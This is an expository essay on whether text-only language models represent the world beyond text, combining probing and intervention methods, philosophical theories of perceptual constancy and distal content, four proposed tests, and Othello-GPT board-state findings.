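# Do world-model findings in text-only language models show representation of the world beyond the text?

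## Text-only models, probes and the question of what an internal state is about

A language model is a computer system that predicts text. Some language models have received only text, with no images, sound or other sensor data. Researchers have still recovered facts about things other than text from the internal activity of these models, including the layout of a game board, the latitude and longitude of cities, the years in which historical figures died and the similarity of colours. They disagree about whether this shows that the models represent parts of the world or that they have absorbed regularities in how people use words, which reflect the world because people mostly write about it.

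The dispute depends on what makes a system's internal state about one thing rather than another. Theories of perception have long dealt with a version of this problem, because eyes receive only light but people see objects. Their answer also offers a standard for language models, but applying it requires some knowledge of how the models work and how researchers study their internal states.

### Next-token prediction

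A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, breaks "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its calculations, are random at the start of training, so its first predictions are no better than chance. The training program feeds it a stretch of real text, such as "The cat is on the", and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. It repeats this over billions of steps.

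The quantity that training reduces is the loss. Williamson (2026), in *AI and humanity's long conversation*, writes it out for a text of tokens t₁ … tₙ:

loss = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The calculation takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adds these up. A token the model predicted with certainty adds 0, and one it gave a 1% chance adds about 4.6.

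The formula contains only tokens and probabilities, so cats enter it only as the word "cat". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the deflationary conclusion some people draw, that a language model does on an enormous scale what older programs did by counting which words follow which. Plain counting cannot be the whole method, because most sequences of even a few words never occur twice. Williamson reports that a Google search found no instance of "tickled an echidna". Williamson also reproduces a page from a geometry textbook on which the next token is the name of a point. A reader who follows the proof can be nearly certain which point it is, unlike one who knows only which symbols are common. Williamson infers that a very good predictor must have some sort of understanding, but the example supports a weaker claim, that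 knowing the subject can improve prediction. It doesn't show whether a given model predicts that way. Beckmann and Queloz stress that the training objective tells us little about how a network meets it, so finding out requires looking inside the network.

The model converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-2-7B, which Meta released in 2023, each vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer updates every token's vector using information from earlier tokens, and a final calculation turns the last layer's vectors into probabilities for the next token. Researchers call the numbers at each layer activations. The model computes new activations for every input, whereas its parameters stay fixed after training. Because the layers mix information across tokens, the activations at the last token of a name can reflect the whole name and the text before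 it.

Fewer language models are text-only than used to be, so one has to check each model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 takes in images as well as text, as *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) reports, and a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 already did. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a pattern of activation in an earlier Anthropic model, Claude 3 Sonnet, that appears when the input mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in any of several languages or is a picture of it. This result cannot show what a model can learn from text alone, since Claude 3 Sonnet also had pictures to learn from. Findings from Llama-2, or from the research models called Pythia, can show this, because those models take only text. Post-training, the further tuning that turns a raw predictor into a usable assistant, is a small complication, because even when the inputs are still text, human judgements of the answers also shape the parameters.

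### Reading the activations

A probe is a small predictor that researchers fit to a model's activations to test whether some property can be read from them. To probe for latitude, for example, a researcher feeds a model thousands of place names, one at a time, and saves the activations at one layer, usually at the last token of the name. Each place then has a list of numbers h from the model and a latitude y from an atlas. Using most of the places, the researcher searches for a list of weights w and a constant b that bring w·h + b as close as possible to y. The researcher then applies the probe, with w and b fixed, to the places left out of the fitting. Only these held-out places count as a test, because a probe with several thousand weights may match the places it was fitted to by memorising them.

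The usual score for a quantity such as latitude is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the probe's prediction and ȳ the average latitude. Perfect prediction gives 1. A probe that does no better than answering with the average every time gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative score. When a weighted sum of this kind succeeds, the property has a linear encoding in the activations.

A probe's success shows that the information is there, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in the second part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare the situation to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) compared versions of a non-language planning system on a block-pushing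 task. Four versions had probe scores within 0.03 of one another in R², but their success rates ranged from 49 to 93 per cent.

A probe's score also needs to be compared with a baseline. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the usual comparisons. Some researchers run the same probe on a network with random parameters, which has learned nothing, and find that it still extracts a surprising amount of information. John Hewitt and Percy Liang (2019) introduced another check, in which researchers assign arbitrary labels to the words, refit the probe, and subtract its accuracy on this meaningless task from its accuracy on the real one. If the difference is small, the probe may be succeeding by memorising.

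For claims about the world, the most important comparison is with static word vectors. A static vector is a list of numbers for a word, computed once from the words that appear near it in a large body of text and identical in every sentence. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, fitted the same kind of probe to static vectors and to two language models, using one large set of places. For coordinates, the static vectors reached an R² between 0.50 and 0.59, Pythia-2.8B about 0.76 and Llama-2-7B about 0.88. Llama-2-7B's score should be compared with 0.59 rather than zero, because fixed word associations already predict coordinates to that extent. The improvement over them still needs explaining.

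### Changing the activations

In an intervention, researchers alter a model's activations directly and check whether the output changes as expected. Millière and Buckner give an example of one common method, activation patching. A researcher runs a model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activations, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" but overwrites one component with the value saved from the French run. If the model now answers "Paris", that component carries information that the answer depends on.

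In an older experiment, from 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues found one unit, in a network that predicted the text of Amazon reviews, whose activation tracked whether the review was favourable. When they held the unit at zero, the network wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, it wrote positive text. The direction of the change matters because damage to almost any part of a network will alter its output somehow. However, Belinkov describes work in which Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical information that probes had easily detected, and the model's predictions did not necessarily get much worse.

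According to Millière and Buckner, mainstream philosophical theories hold that a state representing some feature must carry information about it, influence behaviour in a way that suits the task, and be able to misrepresent it. Probes provide evidence about the first condition, and interventions about the second. The third is harder to test, because we can't call a state mistaken without first knowing what it was supposed to match. A state's effect on a model's output doesn't settle that, since a state that encoded only word associations could drive the output just as effectively as one that encoded geography.

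### Proximal input and distal property

When light from a snake falls on a retina, a state forms in the brain. The pattern of light is the proximal input, meaning what reaches the system directly. The snake's length and distance are distal properties, which belong to something beyond the input and affect the brain only through it. In *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* (2019), Justin Garson asks what makes the brain state a representation of the snake rather than of the snake-shaped impression on the retina. This is known as the distality problem. The state varies with both the snake and the impression, so the fact that it varies with the snake does not solve the problem. One influential answer appeals to perceptual constancy, the capacity to represent a thing as the same even when the light from it varies greatly.

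For a text-only model, the proximal input is a sequence of tokens. Iwan Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), calls such models text-bound because their inputs and outputs consist solely of text. The distal properties are those of whatever the text is about, such as a city's location. These properties are connected to the model's internal states through people. A city's location affects whom its inhabitants trade with and what weather they talk about. Some of them write, and some of that writing ends up in a training set.

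A city name also differs from light on the retina, which carries information about the snake currently in front of the eye. The name's letters carry no information about the city's latitude. If a probe recovers a latitude from the activations that follow the name, the connection comes from the training texts in which the name appeared.

### Two readings of a city's name

Maputo, the capital of Mozambique, lies at about 26 degrees south and 33 degrees east. Suppose a model reads the name and a probe recovers roughly those coordinates from the model's activations. On the first reading, the activations encode where Maputo is. On the second, they encode which words tend to appear near its name, such as "Mozambican", "Portuguese", "Indian Ocean" and the names of towns across the South African border. The names of nearby cities tend to appear with similar words, so a probe trained on enough cities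 can convert these associations into coordinates. In that case, the coordinates come more from the probe than from the model.

Barenholtz looked for words that could support such a conversion. In static vectors, the names of places farther south lie closer to "mozambican", "madagascar" and "dengue", and those of places farther east lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred". None of these words is a coordinate, and each tracks latitude or longitude only loosely, with a correlation of 0.45 at best. But a weighted sum of many loose indicators can be a fairly good one.

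The two readings predict mostly the same probe results, because a place's location partly determines which words usually appear near its name. Their predictions differ when the location stays the same but those words change. Maputo was called Lourenço Marques until 1976, and the old name presumably appears more often near mentions of colonial governors and steamship lines. A state that encodes the location should be much the same for both names, while a state that encodes the words usually found near a name should differ between them. A real model may do some of each. Barenholtz does not conclude that language models lack an internal model of the world, because Llama-2's advantage over static vectors could reflect a subtler record of word associations or something different in kind, and the comparison cannot fully separate the two.

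### What "world model" means

Researchers often frame the question as whether language models have "world models". In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that the term has no agreed definition, and that the answer differs greatly depending on which definition is used.

One definition comes from work on robots and game-playing agents. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) defines world models as describing how the world evolves and how actions influence what happens next. *From Tokens to States* (2026) formalizes this as a set of states, a set of actions, a function that gives the probabilities of the next state for a given state and action, and a distribution over starting states. Every language model that generates text token by token satisfies this definition automatically. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice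 of a token, and the next state is the text with that token added. Because the definition allows the "world" to be the text itself, it doesn't help distinguish the two readings of Maputo.

Mitchell's own definition is much stricter. In her sense, a world model is compressed, captures causal structure, yields predictions and can be run as a simulation. Millière and Buckner likewise speak of internal representations that simulate aspects of the external world. Mitchell borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas, a researcher at MIT, that runs from a look-up table through a map and an orrery (a moving mechanical model of the planets) to a full simulator. A map of the solar system shows which planet is nearest the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. Decoded coordinates are map-like at best, so requiring simulation would rule them out as world models regardless of what they are coordinates of.

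Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose something weaker and easier to test, and "world model" has their sense from here on. A network contains a world model when a simple function, typically a linear probe, takes its activations to a simple description of the world that produced its data. In symbols, for any state of the world w,

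g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

In the Maputo case, φ(w) is the city's coordinates, α is the whole process by which the world produces text, f₁ is the network up to the layer under study, and g is the probe. The equation only has to hold approximately.

To exclude trivial cases, Li and colleagues add conditions. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function could have extracted it directly from the input data, and "emergent" if none could extract it from the network's output. It is "causal" if it helps to determine some aspect of that output. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), among others, includes this last condition in the definition itself. Li and colleagues warn that more work would be needed to show that a language model's geography is learned in their sense, because co-occurrence statistics, counts of how often words appear near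 each other, already contain a rough linear model of where places are. The basic definition is therefore compatible with either reading of Maputo, and calling something a world model does not establish what it is about.

The best-known candidates for representations of the world beyond the text come from a network trained on Othello moves and from language models. Researchers have decoded the board position from the Othello network's activations, and places, dates and the similarities among colours from those of language models. Other experiments examine whether a model treats a situation the same way when different routes lead to it, and how a model tracks the length of a line of text, which is a property of the text itself.

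## Perceptual constancy as a condition for representing the world

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge made the most detailed case for treating constancy as the mark of representation. He asks what separates a sensory state that is merely an effect of an animal's surroundings from one that can be right or wrong about them. His answer, constancy, comes from the science of vision and does not require the animal to have language or to think about its own perceiving. This makes constancy a useful starting point for studying language models, because researchers can look for something like it in a model without first deciding whether the model thinks.

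### Sensory registration and perception

Amoebas and humans are both sensitive to light. Burge accepts that anatomy shows a continuum between them, but he holds that humans perceive and amoebas do not. In *Reply to Block*, Burge (2014) calls the simpler kind of state registration. A registrational state correlates with the feature of the environment that causes it, and doing so is its function. Accuracy conditions are the ways the environment must be for a state to be accurate. A perceptual state has them by nature, while a registrational state has none.

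Anyone can assign accuracy conditions to a thermostat, but according to the review of Burge's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, what matters to Burge is whether those conditions help explain anything. Suppose a lamp warms a thermostat, and the heating goes off in a cold room. The temperature at the sensor explains this completely, and saying that the thermostat was mistaken about the room adds nothing. Burge argues that vision scientists, by contrast, need the notions of accuracy and error to explain how people see things correctly and when they fall into illusions.

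Burge also distinguishes accuracy from usefulness. If extra alarms from an animal's predator detector made it stronger and more agile, they might increase its fitness, but they would still be false. He told Carlos Muñoz-Suárez in the interview *Anti-Individualism and Perceptual Representation* (2014) that the job of a perceptual state is "to get something right, not to get something done". The distinction matters for language models because their training rewards only good prediction. If Burge is right, a state does not have accuracy conditions about cities or colours just because it improves a model's predictions.

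### Size from a visual angle

Perception has to overcome underdetermination, which is the fact that one proximal input could have come from many different distal causes. Size gives a simple example. When the eye is level with the middle of an upright object of height h at distance d, the object fills an angle of

θ = 2 arctan(h / 2d)

A person 1.8 m tall takes up about 10 degrees of the visual field at 10 m and about 5 degrees at 20 m. A child 0.9 m tall at 10 m also takes up about 5 degrees, as does anything else whose height is 0.09 times its distance, such as a 9 m house at 100 m. The angle alone therefore does not determine an object's height. Yet people see an adult who walks from 10 m to 20 m away as staying roughly the same height, and they see that the child at 10 m is shorter than the adult at 20 m, even though both take up the same angle.

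The formula can be rearranged as h = 2d tan(θ/2), so a visual system can calculate an object's height from θ if it also has a value for the distance. It can get that value from other features of the light, including the small differences between the images in the two eyes. Burge uses the term "formation principles" for the regularities by which such processing turns a retinal pattern into a perception of one of its many possible causes. These regularities favour causes that are common where the animal lives. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, give the example of walking around a square table. The changing images could have come from a table that keeps changing shape, but such tables are rare, and the processing works as if there were none.

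The perceiver does not apply these principles as rules, and nothing in the visual system represents them. Burge compares them to Kepler's laws, which describe how the planets move even though nothing in the solar system represents those laws. On Burge's account, vision depends on patterns in the environment, so relying on statistical regularities does not by itself disqualify a system from representing the world. This applies to the objection, sometimes made against language models, that they "only" exploit patterns in their data.

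The same processing that yields constancy also makes error possible. An Ames room is a distorted room that looks rectangular from one viewpoint, so a person in the far corner seems as close as a person in the near one. If an adult 20 m away seems to be 10 m away, the formula gives a height of 0.9 m, and the adult looks like a child. The retinal angle is correct for an adult at 20 m. The perceived height is wrong, and it counts as an error only because the perceptual state is about the person's height rather than the size of the image.

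This is why constancies are so important to Burge. He considers them certainly sufficient for perception, and he conjectures that they are also necessary.

### From many inputs to one distal cause

Burge thinks that attempts to reduce representation to causes and biological functions fail. Philosophers who attempt the reduction have nevertheless borrowed constancy to solve the distality problem, which is hard for them. For example, certain cells in a toad's midbrain become active when a worm moves past, and the toad tries to catch it. Natural selection favoured toads that responded to worms, which seems to be a reason to say that the cells' activity is about the worm. But toads respond to worms by responding to worm-shaped images on the retina, so selection favoured that response too. An appeal to function therefore doesn't settle whether the activity is about the worm or the retinal image.

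Fred Dretske faced this difficulty in his 1986 paper "Misrepresentation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes his example of ocean bacteria with internal magnets. The magnets direct the bacteria towards magnetic north, which leads them down into the low-oxygen sediment where they can live. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up to their deaths. In that case, the internal magnets have failed if their function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but they have worked correctly if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Dretske concluded that nothing settles which function is the right one in a creature with only one way of detecting its target.

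A creature may instead have several ways of detecting the same thing. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates Dretske's idea with a kangaroo rat that can detect a rattlesnake by sight or by sound. Either input produces the same internal state. It would be arbitrary to say that the state represents only the visual image or only the rattle, which seems to favour the snake. But the state could still represent something proximal, the combination "this image or that sound". Dretske answered that some animals can learn new cues without limit. If the rat learns to recognise the snake's smell as well, the list of inputs grows, so no fixed list captures what the state has represented all along.

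This solution may be too strict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it seems to rule out representations from innate sensory systems, which do not learn their cues, and that Dretske appears to have dropped the general requirement by 1988.

In 2018, Peter Schulte proposed an alternative that relies on constancy. A toad's visual system normally responds in the same way to an object 1 cm high whether its retinal image measures 2 degrees or 32 degrees. By the formula above, those images correspond to distances of about 29 cm and less than 2 cm. The object is present every time, while the image varies. However, one or another of the images is also present every time, so Schulte added that a state represents its "least disjunctive" normal cause, meaning the one that least resembles a list joined by "or". He also added a condition of immediacy to exclude causes that are too remote.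 Suppose, for example, that toads need potassium and catch insects that turn red after eating it. The redness and the potassium meet the other conditions equally well, so Schulte chose the redness, which comes later in the causal chain.

Garson objected to all three parts. Constancy is only one way for many inputs to produce the same state, and Schulte gave no reason to prefer it to Dretske's more general requirement, which also covers combinations of sight, sound and touch. The preference for non-disjunctive causes gives the right answer but, in Garson's view, has no independent motivation. The choice between redness and potassium concerns which property of the insect the toad represents, but the distality problem is whether the toad represents the insect at all.

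In *Constancy Mechanisms and Distal Content*, Schulte (2022) replied that these criticisms fail and criticised the Dretskean alternative. Garson had anticipated one defence, that Schulte meant to explain only sensory perception and so could set aside states that receive input from several senses. That defence is reasonable for a theory of toad perception, but the general version, which is not limited to the senses, is more useful for language models. They have no senses, but many different inputs could lead to the same state. For example, a city's current name, its former name and a description of it can all stand for the same place.

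### A proximal feature that also stays constant

Constancy rules out any particular retinal image as the thing represented, but not every feature of the images, because some features may stay the same whenever the distal property does. In *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, Balthazar bases an objection to Schulte on this point, using a simple mechanism for colour constancy.

Suppose a white surface that reflects all the light falling on it sits next to a grey surface that reflects half. Under light of intensity 6, the surfaces send light of intensity 6 and 3 to the eye. When the lighting drops to 3, they send 3 and 1.5, so the white surface now sends as much light as the grey one did before. A visual system can still achieve constancy, seeing the white surface as white in both conditions, if it treats whichever region sends the most light as white and scales the other accordingly.

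But "sends the most light to the eye" is a property of the proximal input. It was present both times, and the mechanism responded to it. If the lighting becomes uneven, so that the white surface receives 3 and the grey one 9, the eye receives 3 from the white surface and 4.5 from the grey one, and the grey surface looks white. Real colour vision is far more complex, but Balthazar argues that leading models of it also rely on some feature of the input that stands in for the distal colour.

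Schulte's preference for the least disjunctive cause does not obviously help, because being the brightest region is a relation between regions, not a list of alternatives. One might object that a surface's own colour is a more natural property than a relation, but Balthazar replies that the physical causes of colour are also relational. An electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between the electron's present orbital and a vacant one. One could appeal instead to the surface's overall disposition to reflect light, but so many different physical structures produce that disposition that it begins to look disjunctive itself.

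Burge can answer Balthazar in a way that Schulte can't. In the interview with Muñoz-Suárez, Burge says that before biologists credit animals with any representations, they refer to bodies and surfaces to explain how those animals eat, mate and navigate. Patterns of stimulation play a much smaller part in these explanations. This gives psychologists a reason, though not a conclusive one, to set aside proximal stimulation as a candidate for what animals perceive.

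The answer works much less well for a text-only model. In training, such a model only predicts text, and an explanation of that activity refers to tokens at every step. If prior activity indicates what a system's states are about, the model's states seem more likely to be about the text. Just as the colour mechanism tracks relative brightness, a state that stays the same across many descriptions of a city might therefore be tracking a more abstract feature of the text, such as the pattern of words that usually accompany the city's name.

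### Whether constancy is enough

Adams and Maher reject Burge's claim that constancy suffices for representation even in animals. They point out that shivering has the function of indicating a drop in the body's core temperature, and that it can misfire, as when an animal shivers at a normal temperature. Burge would class shivering as a mere sensory response, because it concerns the animal's own body, and perception of the size of a table, for example, as representation, because it concerns something further away. Adams and Maher ask why distance should make such a difference. To the possible answer that constancy separates reality from appearance, they reply that the retinal image is just as real as the table, and that it can't count as an appearance because, by Burge's own account, it doesn't represent anything.

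They also doubt that representation depends on variation in the image. A sphere, unlike a cube, projects the same shape from every direction, and it would be odd if people represented cubes but not spheres.

A defender of Burge has a fairly good reply to the sphere example. The sphere's image still grows and shrinks with distance, and the capacity that handles its shape also handles shapes whose images vary in shape. Burge's condition concerns the capacity, so it need not apply separately to each object. On shivering, the defender can say that the relevant difference is the kind of explanation needed, not distance. In size perception, many possible causes fit the same input, and scientists have to explain how the perceiver ends up in a state that is correct for one of them. They can explain shivering just by describing a signal, a response and how the response aids survival.

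That reply depends on Burge's claim that vision science can't do without the notion of accuracy. Springle (2019) disputes this claim in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*. Some computer vision researchers build systems that guide action rather than describe scenes. One such system steers a camera to follow a suspect without identifying what it is following. If biological vision works similarly, its states might guide action well or badly without describing anything accurately or inaccurately. Burge's argument is then only as secure as the one approach within vision science that it relies on.

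Adams and Maher also argue that a system genuinely answers to a norm only if it can change its own behaviour after breaking it. A person who decides to keep quiet and then notices that he is talking can stop, but an open window can do nothing when someone says it should be shut. Constancy mechanisms often produce under-constancy, in which the perceived size or shape is a compromise between the object's real properties and those of its image, and they cannot adjust when this happens. On this view, their states are about things only in a borrowed sense, just as the window is open "wrongly" only by someone else's standard.

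The evidence for under-constancy is strong. Springle cites a 1977 review by V. R. Carlson, which found that the results of constancy experiments depend on what the experimenter asks. People who report an object's apparent size or shape show perfect constancy or under-constancy, while people who report what they believe its real size or shape is show constancy or overshoot. In 1902 Franz Hillebrand asked people to arrange cords on a table so that the cords looked parallel, and they arranged them to spread apart with distance.

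However, under-constancy does not show that perception lacks a distal object, because calling a perceived height too small already compares it with the person's actual height. The demand for self-correction is also questionable, because a state can be false even if its owner cannot find out. Adams and Maher concede that constancy mechanisms may suffice when they belong to a larger system that can respond to errors. They suggest vervet monkeys as a possible case, since there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls. Burge attributes perceptual states to whole animals, not to the mechanisms that produce them, and many animals can look again. The two sides are therefore likely to agree about many actual animals, although Burge would deny that the ability to look again gives the first look its content.

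### Four tests for a text-only model

The four tests below adapt these theories to text-only models. Burge, Dretske and Schulte did not propose these tests, and a model that passed them would not meet Burge's conditions for perception.

The invariance test is based on perceptual constancy and on Dretske's idea that many inputs can lead to one state. A researcher changes the text while keeping the worldly fact the same, and checks whether the internal state stays the same. For Maputo, the inputs might be the city's present and former names and the phrase "the capital of Mozambique". The activations as a whole will differ, because they also carry information about the words, but the part that encodes location should stay constant. The researcher should fit a probe on one kind of wording and apply it unchanged to another, because otherwise the constancy might come from the probe. A made-up name,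 introduced in the prompt with a description of the city, would make the test harder and would resemble Dretske's new cues. Human constancy is often partial, so the test should measure the degree of constancy instead of giving a pass or fail.

The discrimination test requires different states when the worldly facts differ, even if the text or the required output is alike. This excludes a state that never changes, which would be perfectly invariant. The requirement follows from underdetermination, as with the child and the distant adult who fill the same angle. Burge likewise requires that a perceiver be able to discriminate whatever a perceptual state represents. Tripoli in Libya and Tripoli in Lebanon are both ports on the Mediterranean, so "Tripoli is a port on the" should continue with the same word for either. But their longitudes differ by more than 20 degrees, so if an earlier sentence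 makes clear which city is meant, a state that encodes location should reflect the difference. The two texts must differ somewhere, because a model computes the same activations whenever it processes the same text.

Balthazar's objection shows why these tests are not enough, since a textual feature could be both constant and discriminating. In the dissociation test, a researcher finds cases where the textual regularity does not match the worldly fact and checks which of them the internal state follows. Places in British territories far to the west of Britain might be suitable, because Barenholtz found that British spellings are associated with places farther east. A researcher could look for places that a probe on static word vectors mislocates, then check whether the language model's state contains the same error.

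This test is more informative when the model's state matches the world than when it matches the text. If the state matches the world where a specific textual regularity would predict something else, the state can't be encoding that regularity, although it might encode a subtler one. A state that matches the text might represent the text, or it might represent the world incorrectly. Vision also makes errors when its usual cues are misleading, and nobody concludes from the Ames room illusion that people see only retinal images. A failure is therefore evidence against representation of the world mainly when the model had enough information to get the fact right.

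A state passes the use test if the model relies on it, so that an error in the state leads to a corresponding error in the output. The test draws more on theories of biological function than on constancy, because in those theories a state's content depends partly on what the state does for the system. Suppose a researcher alters the activations for Maputo so that a probe decodes the location of Lima. If the model relies on that state, it should now place Maputo on the Pacific coast and misjudge its distance from Johannesburg accordingly. The test can also use errors that occur without intervention. If a probe places a city 500 km too far north, a model that relies on the state should give answers about the city that are wrong in the same direction.

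### What perception requires beyond the tests

Burge's theory has further requirements that the tests leave out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, he holds that perception must be sensory and representational, separate features of the environment from their effects on the perceiver, involve constancies, and be attributable to an individual. Burge treats perception as belonging to a particular sense, such as sight or hearing, and a text-only model has no sensory system of this kind. Tokens do reach the model from outside, but people chose them to convey something, unlike the light reflected from a city.

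Perception must also refer to particular things. In *Reply to Block*, Burge compares the structure of a perceptual state to the phrase "that F", as in "that round thing", where "that" picks out something present. For the perception to be accurate, the thing it picks out must also have caused it. Maputo helped cause the texts from which a model learned, but when the model processes the name today, the immediate cause is a user who typed it, and nothing need have happened in the city to prompt this. Similarly, a person may learn a lot about Maputo from a letter without seeing the city.

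The remaining condition is that some perceptions must belong to a whole individual, which Burge connects with behaviour by the whole animal, such as eating or fleeing. The use test shows only that one part of a network affects the output. It does not show that the state of that part belongs to an individual, or whether that individual would be the network, a single conversation or the assistant character the network produces.

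A model could therefore pass all four tests without perceiving anything. It could keep a constant state for Maputo under every name, separate the two Tripolis, resist misleading associations and use these states in its answers, all without senses or any contact with those places. The tests examine how a state behaves when texts and facts vary, not how it is connected to a particular object here and now.

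However, Burge recognises representations that are not perceptions, so a system that does not perceive may still represent. Some animals navigate with mental maps that do not belong to any one sense. People can think about economic recessions and the latitudes of cities, although vision represents neither. Burge also told Muñoz-Suárez that some concepts get their content through communication with other people, on whom we rely for our connection to the environment. A text-only model's position seems closer to this than to perception, but the people Burge has in mind can also perceive, and he says that much of mental life depends on perception. His theory does not settle whether communication alone could be enough, so that question is left to theories on which structural correspondence or training history determines content.

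## Board positions recovered from a model trained on Othello moves

The four tests are hard to apply to a city, because nobody can list everything that the training texts imply about it. They are easier to apply to a board game, because a short program can calculate the position after any list of moves, and researchers can compare a model's internal states with the correct position at every step. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network they called Othello-GPT only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It is a language model only in a loose sense, since its tokens are the names of squares. But it learned by predicting the next token, as Llama-2 did, and the researchers did not give it the rules, a picture of the board or any hint that the tokens name places on a grid.

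### The game and its record

Black and White take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. At the start, Black has discs on D4 and E5, and White has discs on D5 and E4. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in an unbroken straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and every trapped disc then changes colour. If Black opens at C5, the white disc on D5 lies between two black discs and turns black. White then has only the disc on E4, and its legal replies are C4, C6 and E6. A player with no legal move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move.

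If White answers at C6, the record of the game so far is "C5 C6". It lists only the squares played, without colours, flips or passes. Moves elsewhere can flip a disc many times without its square appearing in the record again. Predicting legal moves therefore seems to require something like keeping track of the board, although a very long list of shortcuts might also work.

Li and colleagues trained one copy of the network on 20 million generated games of random legal moves, and a second on championship games from a collection of about 140,000. Neither copy was rewarded for winning. On new games, the first copy's top choice of move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time and the second copy's 5.17 per cent, compared with 93.29 per cent for an untrained network. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that open at C5, which make up a quarter of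 all possible games. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

A stricter measure is the total probability that the model gives to illegal moves. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that this probability rises as the game goes on, reaching 7.1 per cent at move 58. The two results are compatible because a model can rank a legal move first and still give some probability to illegal ones.

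### From black and white to mine and theirs

Li and colleagues next trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly. Their lowest error rate was 20.4 per cent, compared with 27 to 29 per cent on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe, which is a small two-layer network, reduced the error to 1.7 per cent in the seventh of the model's eight layers. The same kind of probe had an error rate of about 26 per cent on an untrained network, so it was not computing the board on its own. For the championship model, the lowest error rate with a nonlinear probe was 9.4 per cent.

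The linear probes had failed because the discs were labelled "black" and "white", and their accuracy had stayed near 75 per cent. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc as "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "theirs" if it belonged to the opponent. Linear probes then reached 90.9 per cent accuracy in the first layer and 99.6 per cent in the seventh.

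The two labellings differ as soon as play begins. After Black's C5 it is White's turn, so the black discs on D5 and E5 are both "theirs". White's reply at C6 traps the disc on D5 and turns it white. It is now Black's turn, so the white disc on D5 is still "theirs", but the black disc on E5 is now "mine".

A little algebra shows why a linear probe can find one labelling and miss the other. Let s be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc's colour is then the product s × t, with +1 for black. If the activations encode s and t separately, a linear probe for colour can only compute

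a·s + b·t + k

This sum has to be positive when s and t are equal and negative when they differ. Adding the two cases in which they are equal gives 2k, so k must be positive, but adding the two cases in which they differ also gives 2k, so k must be negative. No choice of weights can satisfy both conditions. Li and colleagues needed a nonlinear probe because it can compute the product of s and t.

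### What disc placement already predicts

*How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) shows that a probe accuracy of 75 per cent isn't evidence of even partial knowledge of the board. Garg compares each probe with a floor, the accuracy that a predictor can reach from a simple summary of the input without using the model. For Othello, the richest summary records whether anyone has played on a square, which player did so and how many moves ago. In effect, this is the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Garg also sets a ceiling, the accuracy that the full input allows, which is 100 per cent because the moves determine the board.

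| Labels | Floor | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.892 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.986 | 0.985 |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than the floor, so disc placement alone can explain its score. For the relative labels, the share of the available improvement that the linear probe achieves is

(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor) = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81)

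or about 92 per cent. That improvement has to come from information about flips, which the summary leaves out. A cleverer summary that included rough guesses about flips would raise the floor, as Garg notes, but it would have to be very good to reach 0.986.

The comparison also shows that ownership is the more interesting part of the board state. The move record directly shows whether a square is empty, because a square is occupied once its name has appeared. Nanda and colleagues found that the network has this information, with 98.9 per cent accuracy, before the end of its first layer. Ownership is much harder to work out because it depends on the order of the moves and their relative positions. On occupied squares alone, Garg's floor is only about 0.65.

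Othello-GPT is a small network, and its results might not apply to others. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven models, including versions of Llama-2 and Mistral, on the same game records. After training on the full set of random games, each model's first choice was illegal less than 0.1 per cent of the time, but error rates were about 3 to 6 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in a row. Earlier training on ordinary language often made a model worse at Othello, especially when it had few games to learn from.

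Yuan and Søgaard also fitted linear maps from one model's activations to another's and found similarities of 69 to 97 per cent. They consider this stronger evidence for a world model than the probes. But they compared the models with each other, not with boards, and the models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games. After training on that many random games, the models still made illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time, so what they had in common was not an accurate board. The legal-move results extend to other networks, but the best evidence about internal boards still comes from probes and interventions on Othello-GPT and closely related models.

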